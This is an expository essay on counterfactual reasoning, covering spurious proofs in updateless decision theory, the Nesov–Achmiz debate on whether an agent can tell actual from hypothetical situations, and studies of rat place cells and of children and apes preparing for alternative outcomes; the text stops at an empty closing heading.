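The agent goes wrong at line 4, "If it takes the $10, it gets $0." It uses this line to predict what it would get by taking the $10, but the line is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, another post by Slepnev, credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem and constructs an agent that a hostile proof searcher misleads with a valid proof.

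*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the programmer has told the agent to look for one particular statement and act only on that, which is not how anyone would try to maximise a payoff. The objection is partly fair, and *Embedded Agency* also admits to cheating slightly by making the $10 the default. An agent that looks for any proof comparing the two notes, and tries short proofs first, takes the $10 in this world, because it is very easy to prove that the $10 note pays $10. But if we rewrite the world program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, that proof gets longer while the bad proof hardly does, so the agent may find the bad proof first.

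Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help. An agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still go through the same proof on the assumption that it does. Allowing for a small chance of a hardware fault only reintroduces the difficulty with the cosmic ray.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents a better solution, which Slepnev developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent can ask an oracle whether a statement has a proof of any length. It first applies the chicken rule, which means that if the formal system proves the agent will not take some action, the agent immediately takes it. If there is no such proof, the agent looks for the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest one.

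Suppose the system proved that taking the $10 leads to $0. It can also prove from the world program that taking the $10 leads to $10, so it could prove that the agent will not take the $10. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, the bad proof does not exist. The agent's act is as determined as before, but the system can't prove in advance what it will be.

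The solution needs an oracle that answers such questions in general, which no computer can implement. The agent also gets stuck if some action has no provable payoff, which often happens in games between different players. The solution works only for the agent's own choices.

### Two attempts at a general method

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to use these ideas to define the best action. One attempt adds a node to Pearl's diagrams for the output of the agent's algorithm. To evaluate an action, we set this node to that action and follow the arrows to everything that depends on the node.

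Nobody knows how to draw the diagram in general. It has to show that an opponent runs the same algorithm as the agent, even if the opponent is written in another programming language or its code is disguised. It also has to cover an opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Even with the right nodes, we need a rule for how changing one mathematical fact affects others. For example, the rule would have to determine what happens to a program that never refers to the agent but tends to agree with it, if the agent's algorithm had a different output. This is Sendłak's question about dependence, but here a computer would have to answer it.

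Their other attempt uses proofs instead of a diagram. The procedure lists the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, checks whether standard arithmetic proves that some action leads to it. In the dilemma between identical programs, it starts with the payoff of 3 and finds no proof for either action, because the two programs cannot act differently. It then tries the payoff of 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to it, and cooperates.

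But the procedure fails when it evaluates a program other than itself. Imagine a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. We ask the procedure which action would have been best, and it happens to check Med before High. Arithmetic proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3", and the procedure recommends Med. This doesn't happen when the procedure evaluates itself, for much the same reason that Slepnev's agent cannot prove the claim about the billion dollars.

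Proof search can sometimes guide a choice, but it is a poor way to assess a choice from outside. Taylor saw the same weakness in counterfactual nonrealism. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists, or even that questions about broken laws of logic are meaningful.

### Does every explanation go in a circle?

Chris Leong, who has written about counterfactuals on LessWrong for several years, thinks these difficulties arise because we can only explain counterfactuals by using counterfactuals. Leong doesn't believe that all possible worlds are real, and concludes that people at least partly construct counterfactuals as tools. This raises the question of why people shouldn't construct crazy ones, such as that the world would explode if they published a blog post. The natural answer is that agents with crazy counterfactuals would do worse, but this compares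 how different agents would do in different circumstances, which is itself counterfactual reasoning.

Leong does not see this as a reason to give up on counterfactuals, since all justification may be circular in the end. Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on the idea. The winning post, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (tailcalled, 2022), compared two pieces of code by their expected performance. Martín Soto objected that deciding which of two decision theories performs better already requires a decision theory. If so, the comparison does not avoid the circularity as intended.

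Another commenter replied that the circle is not specific to counterfactuals, because any claim depends on others if we keep asking for reasons, and we stop when we have enough for our purposes. This may be true, but Goodman's match example involves a more specific circle, in which the definition of "would" contains "would". Some philosophers accept this circle too. Stalnaker, for example, does not try to define nearness without using counterfactuals.

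Running a method is also different from justifying it. A computer can carry out Pearl's three steps without having the concept of a counterfactual. Leong grants that symbols can be manipulated this way, but thinks nobody could understand the procedure without the concept. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, asks what justifies one method of evaluating counterfactuals over another, and notes that philosophers usually appeal to intuitive judgments or to English usage. An engineer could not use either to decide which method to build into a robot.

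The best reply to Leong seems to be that some of the comparison is factual. Robots with crazy counterfactuals actually fall down the stairs, and we can count the broken wheels. Selection could favour sensible planners, as it could favour good tables, without anyone comparing imagined worlds. Leong agrees that evolution has tied our counterfactuals to reality. But we can count only the results of choices that robots actually made. An engineer choosing a planner for a building that no robot has entered must still ask how each planner would do there.

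## The argument that actual and counterfactual situations look the same from inside the agent

An engineer choosing a planner for a building that no robot has entered can find out at least one thing without a trial. She can take any set of sensor readings, follow the program through line by line, and see which door it would open. She works in the same way whether the robot will get those readings on its first morning or never. This suggests an argument that an agent can't tell from the inside whether its own situation is actual:

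1. An agent's response is a function of its observations, so the same observations always produce the same response.
2. This function has a definite value for every possible observation, including those that the agent never makes.
3. The steps that lead to the value have the same form whether or not the agent ever makes the observation.
4. So nothing inside the agent marks a situation as actual.
5. So the difference between an actual situation and a merely possible one lies in circumstances outside the agent.

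"Observations" has to cover everything that can affect the response. A robot that remembers a fall may turn away from a door it used to open, although its camera shows the same door. So its memory, clock and any random numbers it uses count as observations too.

### The green sky

Vladimir Nesov, who worked with Slepnev on the agent with an oracle, defended most of this argument against another LessWrong user, Said Achmiz, in the comments on Heighn's 2021 post *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, tells an agent to ask which output of its own decision function would have the best results. Its supporters often test it on puzzles about predictors. Nesov warned that readers of these puzzles wrongly assume the situation described is real. Achmiz asked what a thought experiment could be about if its situation was not supposed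 to be real.

Nesov's main example was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the big box only if it predicts that you will leave the small box alone when you see the big one full. If you would take both boxes, you will never see the big box full. But to decide to leave it empty, the predictor still had to work out what you would do if you saw it full. So "You see a full box and take both" correctly states your response, even though it describes something that does not happen.

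Nesov called such a situation "impossible", meaning that it does not happen, or happens only with very low probability, given the policy the agent actually follows. Achmiz objected that this definition counts some things that can happen as impossible, which is not how people use the word. Achmiz also thought it made no sense to say that something happening to you might be impossible, because whatever is happening to you is real.

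Nesov replied that you can't know something is happening just because you see it happen. Suppose someone asks how you would react if the sky turned green. The imagined you sees a green sky in the same way that you see a blue one, but the sky is not actually green.

This did not persuade Achmiz, and Nesov suspected that the word "you" was causing the trouble. He restated the point for a procedure *f* that takes a text and returns 0 or 1. The procedure is pure, meaning that its result depends only on the text and that running it has no other effects. It is also total, meaning that it returns a result for every text. Nobody in the history of the world ever runs *f* on the text "green sky", but *f*("green sky") is still 0, rather than 1 or undefined.

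Nesov left the inside of *f* unspecified. Suppose that it counts the letters in the text, divides by 2 and returns the remainder:

| Step | "blue sky", which *f* often receives | "green sky", which *f* never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Count the letters | 7 | 8 |
| Divide by 2 and keep the remainder | 1 | 0 |
| Return | 1 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in their numbers. If you saw only one of them, you couldn't tell whether anyone would ever run *f* on that text. Nesov made the same claim about the intermediate steps of any such procedure. In Nesov's terms, these steps are the procedure's "experience" of observing its input and forming a response, and they are well defined even if they never take place.

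### What a function returns if nobody calls it

Achmiz rejected this account of programs as well as the one about people, arguing that a function nobody calls returns nothing, neither 0 nor 1. Nesov had objected that "nothing" is the wrong type of answer, since *f* can only return 0 or 1. Achmiz replied that 0 and 1 are the wrong type of answer to a question about a response that never happens.

Achmiz made the same point about seeing, arguing that if something isn't happening, nobody is seeing it happen. Nesov thought that even an unreal seeing "proceeds in a specific way", but Achmiz held that it does not proceed at all. Achmiz accepted that you can ask what you would do if the sky turned green, but held that the answer must assume the sky really has turned green, so the question doesn't involve anyone seeing a green sky while the sky is blue. On that assumption, Achmiz would act as if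 the sky had turned green and would not declare it impossible.

Part of this dispute is about the word "return". Achmiz uses it for an event, and Nesov for a mathematical relation between an input and an output. If nobody has ever added 3,487 and 1,904, their sum is still 5,391, but nobody has ever got that answer by adding them. Both claims are true, and the second step of the argument needs only the mathematical one.

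Achmiz is more convincing about seeing. Seeing happens at a particular time in a particular brain or machine, so a mathematical relation is not enough. The right-hand column of the table lists the steps that *f* would go through, but no procedure is carrying them out.

But anyone who fills in the column has counted the letters and divided by 2, and so has arguably run *f* on "green sky" by hand. Nesov partly accepted this, saying that a proof that the answer is 0 is arguably evidence that the evaluation has taken place. However, one can sometimes prove facts about a value without working it out. Nesov's example was a proof that *f*("green sky") equals *g*("blue sky"), where *g* is some other procedure.

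To see how such a proof could work, let *g* do the same as *f*, except that it also counts the space. We can match the four letters of "blue" with the first four of "green", the space with the "n", and "sky" with "sky". Nothing is left over, so *f* and *g* get the same count and return the same result, and we know this without knowing whether the result is 0 or 1.

LessWrong users have also argued about when working out what a program would do amounts to running it. One imagined a man who insists that his computer can't run JavaScript and merely analyses JavaScript programs and displays what they would have displayed. Such a computer obviously does run JavaScript. Another user described a program known only from its records, which show that it turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200. Without running the program or even having its code, we can predict that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000.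 So a predictor has to go through all of a program's steps only in some cases.

How an agent would respond to inputs it never receives can therefore affect what actually happens. Suppose a warehouse owner wants a robot that turns back from smoke. She buys one because she has proved from its code that it turns back whenever its smoke reading is above a certain level. No fire ever breaks out, so the robot never gets such a reading, but it is in her warehouse because of how it would respond to one.

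### From a function to a robot

It is less obvious that a physical agent has a total function of this kind. Real programs sometimes crash or run forever, so they return no value for some inputs. An engineer can fix this with a time limit and a default movement. But smoke hot enough to produce a very high reading might also melt the robot's processor. The program's value for that reading is "turn back", but the robot would not turn back. We can work out the program's value mathematically, but what the robot would do in a fire is an ordinary counterfactual question. Answering it requires Lewis's or Pearl's method, or some other account of "would".

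The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticism of functional decision theory Heighn's post answers, raised a different difficulty. He thinks no objective fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then reverses the sign of the result. If it has the opposite meaning there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

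Heighn replied that the calculators run different algorithms that both depend on the same function, whatever anyone takes the signs to mean. This doesn't answer MacAskill, because it assumes that the extra sign is an extra step, which he says depends on interpretation. But the argument about actuality doesn't depend on settling this. When someone enters 6 + 9, the foreign calculator displays a minus sign and then 15, and on either interpretation, what it displays is a function of the keys pressed. MacAskill's objection is more of a problem for the claim that a predictor and the person it predicts run the same algorithm.

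An observation is also different from the situation it seems to show. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* discusses a driver who gives people a lift into town only after predicting that they will keep their side of the bargain there. If the driver predicts perfectly, a person who always defects is never picked up, so a story in which such a person arrives in town contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, so we can't use the story to work out what the person would do there. Now suppose the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anybody if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number was 120, we can consistently imagine that it was 1 and ask what the defector would have done in town.

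Treating the agent as a function *f* avoids the contradiction without adding any random numbers. "You are in town" is just a text, and a program can have a response to it even if no consistent world contains that program in that town. But because the input is only text, *f* having a value for "green sky" does not imply that there is any situation, actual or merely possible, in which someone sees a green sky.

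### Observations that give themselves away

According to the fourth step, nothing inside the agent marks a situation as actual. Another commenter on Heighn's post, who was defending Nesov, gave an example that can also count against this claim. A program called TitForTatBot plays a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or defect, and it copies its opponent's previous move. Someone starts it with a false record of 100 rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. The program responds to this history, which never happened, by cooperating, because its opponent cooperated in the last recorded round.

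But a program that could examine its own rule could have worked out, without any outside information, that this wasn't a true record of its own play. An agent that copies its opponent's last move would have cooperated from the second round on. Achmiz similarly suggested that a bot with higher reasoning abilities might suspect somebody of tampering with its memory.

So an agent can sometimes tell from its observations that the situation they report is not actual, but no similar check could prove that it is. If the false record had shown 100 rounds in which both players cooperated, it would have fitted the program's rule perfectly and still been false.

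Achmiz also thought we should be careful about which of our beliefs we doubt. In the puzzle that started the discussion, you see a bomb in one of two boxes. A note says a predictor put it there after predicting that you would choose the other box. You have also learned that this predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. If these facts seem inconsistent, Achmiz would doubt the claim about the predictor's accuracy long before doubting the bomb. This is sensible advice for someone who really is looking at a bomb, but Nesov could reply that someone in a simulation would take the same advice and be wrong about the bomb.

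This argument requires the simulated person and the real one to have the same observations. One commenter pointed out that if the predictor wrote the note after running the simulation, the simulated person never saw a note. Two calculators of the same model give different answers if people press different buttons. Two situations are guaranteed to look the same from inside an agent only if everything that affects its response is the same in both.

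These examples also show that "not actual" can mean two things. An agent may really run but observe something false, as TitForTatBot did when its record showed a history that never happened. Or a program may never run on the input at all, as with *f* and "green sky". The argument is much more convincing in the first case, because an agent exists that can be mistaken about where it is. Nesov intended the stronger claim that your response is well defined even for an observation that you never make, that nobody simulates, and that no predictor considers. The response is well defined, but it does not follow that anyone is having that observation and can't tell that it is unreal.

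### Programs that say "I think, therefore I am"

Benja Fallenstein asked what would follow if the program that nobody runs were a person. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being with a normal human body and behaviour but no consciousness. Fallenstein's "l-zombie", short for "logical zombie", is a program that would compute a certain human being's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anyone ran it. It has no body, and because nobody ever runs it, it isn't conscious. Fallenstein suspected that there are no l-zombies, since the universe is probably infinite and every physically possible brain would then exist somewhere in it. Fallenstein wanted to know how you should reason if this is wrong and only some possible people exist.

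An l-zombie would say, just as you do, that it has experiences and so cannot be an l-zombie. If the universe is not enormous, nearly all possible human lives belong to programs that nobody runs. So if you couldn't use your own experience as evidence, you would have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie.

Fallenstein was unwilling to accept this and responded with the rule of concluding from your experiences that you physically exist. The l-zombies, which reason as you do, also adopt the rule and wrongly conclude that they physically exist. But nobody experiences their mistakes, and everyone who is conscious and follows the rule is right. Fallenstein therefore endorsed the rule provisionally, but was still uncomfortable with the idea that a mathematical process explains everything we say about consciousness while consciousness itself needs something more.

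Several readers objected that l-zombies can't get anything wrong, because they can't do anything. One compared them to a calculator that nobody switches on. It will never display the sum of 6 and 9, even if we are certain it works perfectly. Similarly, the fact that a program would believe it was conscious if someone ran it does not imply that it is conscious when nobody runs it.

Another reader explained the mistake by comparing two imagined worlds, one where somebody runs the program and one where nobody does. The program outputs "I am conscious" only in the world where it runs, and there the statement is true. It seems false only if we check it against the world where the program doesn't run.

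This objection seems right, and it helps Fallenstein. If l-zombies don't draw conclusions, the rule "I have experiences, so I exist" never leads anyone to a false belief, and Fallenstein doesn't need to excuse its failures by saying that nobody experiences them.

One reader gave the strongest defence of talking about the output of programs that nobody runs, comparing it to a distant digit of pi, which has a definite value whether or not anyone calculates it. This reader agreed with the point about the calculator and accepted that a program must run before it can do anything in our world, but believed that consciousness belongs to the program itself, so that running it makes no difference and the idea of an l-zombie is meaningless. Another reader answered that consciousness is a property of the process of running the program.

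The argument about *f* doesn't support the view that consciousness doesn't need a running program. It shows that a program has a definite output, just as pi has definite digits, but no one thinks that the digits of pi are conscious because they are definite. Even an actual run with the right output may not be enough. One reader imagined two machines that each take a complete description of the world and output the world's state ten seconds later. One simulates the laws of physics, while the other looks up the answer on an immensely long tape. The reader thought that the lookup would produce no experience. If that is right, consciousness depends on the steps a machine takes and not only on its output.

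The argument has more force when applied to choice. What an l-zombie would do usually makes no difference. But an accurate predictor might decide how to treat you by working out what you would do in a situation that never arises, as in the counterfactual mugging thought experiment. Your program's output for that situation then affects the actual world, whether or not anyone is ever conscious in that situation. So when you choose how to respond, you can't assume that the situation you observe is actual, because the predictor relies on your program's response to it even if it never occurs.

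One reader thought that nobody could predict a person in this way without running at least part of that person's mind. Fallenstein answered that a predictor could study what someone had written on a forum. A real person wrote those comments and may have been thinking about that situation, but imagining a situation is different from being in it. Fallenstein expected that a well-designed AI would not need to base its decisions on "I compute, therefore I am", but still wanted to know what the physical world is like, even if knowing would not affect any decision.

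### Which description to act on

The argument does establish likeness in form. A program would take the same kind of steps for an input it never gets as it takes for one it gets every day. If an actual and a counterfactual situation give it exactly the same input, the steps are exactly the same too.

The argument does not show that an agent can use its descriptions of actual and possible situations alike, because that question concerns one agent with several descriptions in memory at once. The argument compares a robot that sees smoke with the same robot as it would be if it saw smoke, not with a robot that sees a clear corridor and imagines smoke. The robot that imagines smoke differs inside from the one that sees it, because the smoke is in its planner rather than its camera data.

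The robot must keep its planner's records distinct from those its sensors produce, for example by labeling each record or storing the two kinds in separate parts of memory. Suppose it is in the corridor with its battery at 20%. If it treats the planner's record "in dock, battery full" as a report of where it is, it will stop looking for power and run flat.

The two records also have different causes. The corridor and the battery caused the sensor record, through the camera and a voltage meter. The planner's record came from a search that started from a map, and the robot could have produced it even if somebody had removed the dock that morning. If the battery drops to 15%, the sensor record changes, but the planner's record stays the same until the robot searches again.

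Nesov could answer that someone might connect a recording of a fire to the robot's camera socket. The robot would then label the smoke "from the camera", even though there was no fire. The same label would appear if we worked out on paper how the program responds to a fire that never happens. So the label shows which part of the robot a record came from, but does not guarantee that the situation is actual.

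An internal sign can be evidence that a situation is actual without being infallible, just as a smoke alarm is evidence of a fire even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. The argument supports the claim that "nothing inside the agent marks a situation as actual" if this means only that no internal sign is infallible. It does not support the stronger claim that no internal sign carries any information about what is actual, which is false for a robot with working sensors.

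The fifth step, that the difference lies outside the agent, needs a similar qualification. Whether the robot's record of smoke is correct depends on something outside the robot, namely whether there is smoke in the corridor. But in normal conditions that smoke also changes what is inside the robot. This step also doesn't make the two situations alike in reality, since it places the difference between them outside the agent. Some philosophers have drawn a conclusion about other possible worlds from people's inability to doubt that they themselves are actual, but that argument needs further premises. Being unable to tell two situations apart also doesn't settle how much weight each should have in a choice.

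An agent might seem able to avoid the problem by choosing a whole policy at once. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *If you're in a situation, then it must be possible?* suggested dividing a decision into two phases. The agent first looks for every place where it occurs in the worlds it cares about, then works out what would happen if a different action or policy were put in all of them. A perfect predictor counts as one of these places because it is equivalent to the agent. While choosing this way, the agent doesn't have to know which place it is in.

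After choosing a policy, a robot still has to carry it out. Suppose it has chosen "turn back if there is smoke, and otherwise go on". To choose this, it worked out what turning back would lead to, but that calculation must not make it turn back while the corridor is clear. The robot has to apply its policy to its current sensor reading, not to the hypothetical one it considered while choosing.

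## What brains and children show about marking a possibility as unreal

A programmer can keep a robot's planned routes apart from its camera data by labelling them or storing them elsewhere. Rats, apes and children also have to choose between paths, cups and exits, and researchers have looked in their brains and behaviour for a similar way to separate possibilities from facts. Some experiments test whether one kind of representation serves for both the actual and the possible, while others test whether an animal or child can tell its guesses from its knowledge.

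### Place cells at a fork

The hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need for memory and for imagining complex scenes, contains place cells. In a rat, each of these cells fires mostly when the animal is in one particular place. By recording enough of these cells, researchers can work out the rat's position from the firing alone, but sometimes the position they get is not where the rat is.

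In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish found a clear example in rats facing a difficult choice at one point in a maze. Rats often pause at such a point and turn toward one path and then another. The review *The hippocampus and exploration* describes how, while the rat was still at the choice point, place cells for locations further ahead began to fire, and the position decoded from the cells' activity moved away from the rat toward the feeders.

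Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded hippocampal cells in 12 rats in a maze that forked into left and right arms. The rats ran at around 50 centimetres per second and had to choose the correct arm without any outside signal. If cells for the right arm fired before a rat went left, they represented a path the rat could have taken but didn't.

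Cells for the two arms often fired in alternate cycles of theta, a rhythm in the rat's hippocampus that repeats about every 125 milliseconds. The decoded position would go down the left arm in one cycle and the right arm in the next. Kay and colleagues counted 141 periods in which it alternated between the arms over at least four cycles in a row. When they shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, only 0.34% of the shuffles contained as much alternation as the real data. The alternation was common while the rats were running, so it did not require them to stop and look around.

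The cells that fire when a rat is in the left arm of a maze also fire when it is still approaching the fork. This is good evidence that rats represent possible and actual places in a similar form. However, researchers learned what each cell stands for by recording where the rat actually was, and then looked for the same firing at other times. This method could hardly have found anything but likeness, and it would miss a separate code for merely possible places if rats also had one.

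It is less clear what the alternation is for. Kay and colleagues could not reliably predict from it which arm the rat would take, even though it looks like a rat weighing up two options. *Firing rate adaptation affords place cell theta sweeps, phase precession, and procession* reproduces the alternation in a simple model network, using the fact that cells become harder to activate after firing. After one arm's cells fire, the other arm's cells are easier to activate and fire next, without anything comparing the two arms. *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences* found that rats also represent paths they do not take in an open field, where there is no fork.

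Other recordings do predict choices. In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, activity in mice waiting at the start of a maze predicted which of two routes they would take, from the third session on. We would expect this whether the hippocampus helped to make the choice or another part of the brain had already made it.

### A mark made of time

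If the same cells represent both the path a rat is on and paths it is not on, the brain needs a way to distinguish them. Comrie, Frank and Kay (2022), in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, point out that a brain could use different cells for each, the same cells at different times, or some mixture. Recordings suggest that rats rely on timing. In the first half of each theta cycle, the firing mostly matches the rat's actual position, and alternatives appear in the second half. When a rat rests, its cells represent its actual position for long stretches, interrupted by short bursts representing other paths, some of which are shortcuts the rat has never taken.

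Loren Frank, who led the rat experiments, told his employer, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, that confusing what is real with what is possible is called a delusion. He added that any connection between this timing and mental illness is highly speculative.

The timing separates where the rat is now from everywhere else, but it does not mark a path as unreal. Kay and colleagues examined 1,683 runs by seven of the rats and found that the arm a rat was about to enter appeared in the second half of the cycle, just like the arm it was about to pass by.

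While a rat runs one way, cells for the opposite direction can also fire in the second half of each cycle. Comrie and colleagues say that this firing could represent a memory, a plan, a different present, or something with no particular time. A robot with this kind of mark could tell its camera data from the rest of its records, but it would need another mark to tell a remembered fall from an imagined one.

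Researchers may also be able to measure a difference that the rest of the brain doesn't use. There is some evidence that activity in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in decisions, is synchronized with activity in the hippocampus during these events. But humans, other primates and bats don't seem to have a continuous theta rhythm, so their brains must either alternate without a steady rhythm, which Kay and colleagues think possible, or use some other mark.

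### One ball and two exits

Behavioural experiments can test whether a subject treats a possibility as only a possibility. In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a simple one. An experimenter drops a ball or a treat into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it may come out of either exit at the bottom. A subject with a hand under each exit always catches it, while a subject who covers only one misses it half the time.

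Two-year-olds did not consistently cover both exits, but most of the older children did. Leahy and Carey's *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* gives more detail from this and later experiments. At two and a half, nearly all children cover only one exit, even after many trials. Around their third birthday, children begin to use both hands but often go back to using one. By their fourth birthday, most use both hands from the first trial.

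The apes did about as well as the two-year-olds, even with as many as 96 trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, give totals for their experiments with 14 primates:

| Animals | Number tested | Covered both exits at some point without training | Kept doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Orangutans | 5 | 1 | 0 |
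| Monkeys | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the animals were therefore physically able to cover both exits, but all of them went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf take this to mean that the animals had not understood why using both hands works. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, elephants tested alone also performed about as well as two-year-olds.

The forked tube seems to be hard because of the uncertainty, rather than because subjects have to do two things at once. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) tested this by giving three-year-olds tubes from which objects were certain to come out of both exits. The children tended to cover both exits, but when they couldn't know which one an object would come out of, they tended to cover only one, even though the movement is the same in both tasks. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and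 uncertain future outcomes* reports the same difference.

The results for chimpanzees are less clear. In *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018), chimpanzees covered two exits on 24.4% of trials when a reward was coming out of each, and on 3.4% when one reward might come out of either. Uncertainty made a large difference, but the two-handed movement itself may also be difficult for them, since they usually failed to cover both exits even when two rewards were coming.

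### A guess treated as a fact

Leahy and Carey explain these failures by distinguishing two ways to represent a possibility. A child with a *modal* representation marks both "it will come out on the left" and "it will come out on the right" as possible, without settling on either. A child with only a *minimal* representation imagines one outcome and treats it as a fact. If it turns out wrong, she replaces it with another guess.

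They call an outcome "merely possible" if, for all the child knows, it might or might not happen. One of the two outcomes will be actual, so the mark they think young children lack means "maybe", not "unreal".

The results of a three-cup test fit their account well. An experimenter hides one sticker in one of two cups and another in a third cup, and the child may look in one cup. Only the third cup is certain to have a sticker. Chimpanzees and children under four choose it about half the time. They would choose it a third of the time if they picked at random, and always if they understood the problem. A child who guesses where the first sticker is, and takes the guess for knowledge, has no reason to prefer the third cup to the one she guessed, so she picks each half the time. She then gets a sticker on 75% of trials (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), so she loses little by her mistake and may not notice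 it.

But a child might also get to 50% by choosing a side of the table at random and then a cup on that side, so the figure alone doesn't show that she mistook a guess for a fact. Another experiment tests for that mistake more directly. When an experimenter shows three-year-olds a closed box and asks whether they know what is in it, they say they don't. But if he first shows three- to five-year-olds a toy lion and a toy tiger and says he is putting one of them in the box, they usually say they do know, and name one. The question can sound like an invitation to guess. When researchers changed the task so that the child could leave the answer to someone better informed, more four-year-olds admitted they didn't know, but three-year-olds still did not.

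Infants seem to do better than these preschoolers. Suppose a snake and a ball are hidden, one in a cup and the other behind a screen. When 12-month-olds see the snake come out from behind the screen, their gaze and pupil size suggest that they work out that the ball is in the cup. Infants of the same age who watch a ball bounce around in a box also expect it to leave by the side with three openings rather than the side with one.

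Leahy and Carey think guessing can explain both results. About half the infants will have guessed that the snake was in the cup, so when it appears from behind the screen they have to change their minds, which takes effort. In the other experiment, an infant who picks one of the four openings at random will expect the ball on the side with three openings on three quarters of the trials. The average over many infants then looks as if each had worked out the odds. Examining single trials could test this explanation. An infant who guesses should be fully surprised on some trials and not at all on others, while an infant who represents the odds should be mildly surprised whenever the ball appears on the less likely side.

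Toddlers can play a pretend game without losing track of what is really going on, which takes one model of reality and another of the game. Leahy and Carey argue that these are models of different things, and that the forked tube is harder because the child needs two conflicting models of the same event, either of which could be right. If so, children can mark something as "not really so" before they can mark it as "maybe so".

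### Other explanations of the failures

A child might understand that there are two possibilities and still fail to prepare for both. Seed and Dickerson's *Future thinking* describes an experiment by Sarah Beck and colleagues in which a toy mouse goes down a forked slide and children put out mats to catch it. Only a minority of three- to five-year-olds put out two mats, yet children of this age could answer questions about where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that failing to prepare for an alternative proves a child cannot represent it. It is less of a problem for Leahy and Carey, because once the mouse has landed, the child knows what happened and has only one alternative to imagine.

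Some researchers think that even infants represent two possibilities, and only later develop the ability to plan for them. Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues base this explanation on measurements of 14-month-olds' pupils. Redshaw and Ganea (2022) discuss it in *Thinking about possibilities*, but suggest that infants may instead have implicit representations of both outcomes, perhaps like those in the rat hippocampus, without being able to reason about how the outcomes are related. This would explain how a rat can represent both arms of a maze when an ape doesn't cover both ends of a tube. But without a separate test for implicit representations, this explanation could fit any mixture of success and failure.

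Working memory is another possible explanation. Leahy and Carey agree that it plays some part but doubt that it is the whole explanation, because ten-month-olds can remember that one bucket holds three crackers and another holds two. The infants keep two models in mind, but these are models of two different buckets, not two versions of the same bucket.

Researchers who think that children's understanding itself changes at about four also disagree among themselves. Two camps set out their differences together in *Could It Be So?*, by Carey, Leahy and colleagues. Redshaw and Suddendorf think that children come to see that their own picture of an event may not match the event. Leahy and Carey think that learning words such as "might" may help children to build the concept. The evidence doesn't yet favour either view. An African grey parrot called Griffin passed a test of this type without having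 mastered such words, so passing doesn't depend on them, though it may not require the concept either.

Easier tests have given mixed results. In one test, the experimenter hides a prize in each of two pairs of containers, then shows the child that one container is empty, so the other one in that pair must have a prize. In a simplified version, children between two and a half and three did as well as five-year-olds had done in earlier experiments. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues replicated this result in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, but when they simplified the three-container test in the same way, children no longer succeeded. If the simplification had revealed an ability to reason about possibilities, children would be expected to succeed with three containers too, since that test should be easier.

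### What chimpanzees do when the task changes

Chimpanzees have done better with other equipment. In one experiment, chimpanzees searching two containers for a single piece of food acted to keep access to both, but only if they had not seen where the food went. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* points out that this conflicts with the minimal account, since an animal that takes its guess for a fact has no reason to keep the other container within reach. Engelmann (2021) likewise concluded that chimpanzees reason about what could be the case as well as what is. In another experiment, a U-shaped tube could drop a reward from either end, and more than half the chimpanzees covered both ends without help.

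Engelmann and colleagues also adapted the forked tube in 2023. They put food on two tilting platforms and dropped a stone that would knock the food off unless the chimpanzee held the platform steady. When the stone could land on either platform, the chimpanzees held both on 72% of trials. When it could land on only one, they held both on 49%.

Redshaw and Suddendorf are not persuaded by the difference of 23 percentage points. They note that the chimpanzees held both platforms on about half of the trials when there was no need to, so holding both does not require thinking about possibilities. The forked tube also had an exit above each piece of food, which may have drawn attention to both. A chimpanzee that simply wants the left piece *and* the right piece will hold both platforms, even if it never considers that the stone will fall on one *or* the other. The original test had only one reward,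 so this explanation could not apply there.

They accept that their own test has a similar weakness, since a child can pass it by putting one hand under each hole without thinking about where the ball might go. They also say they never claimed that apes cannot represent alternatives. An ape might represent "maybe left" and "maybe right" without grasping that exactly one of them will happen. The container experiments are harder to explain away than the platform experiments, and they make it doubtful that chimpanzees always treat their guesses as facts, but they do not show that chimpanzees understand how the alternatives exclude each other.

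### Two models in an adult's mind

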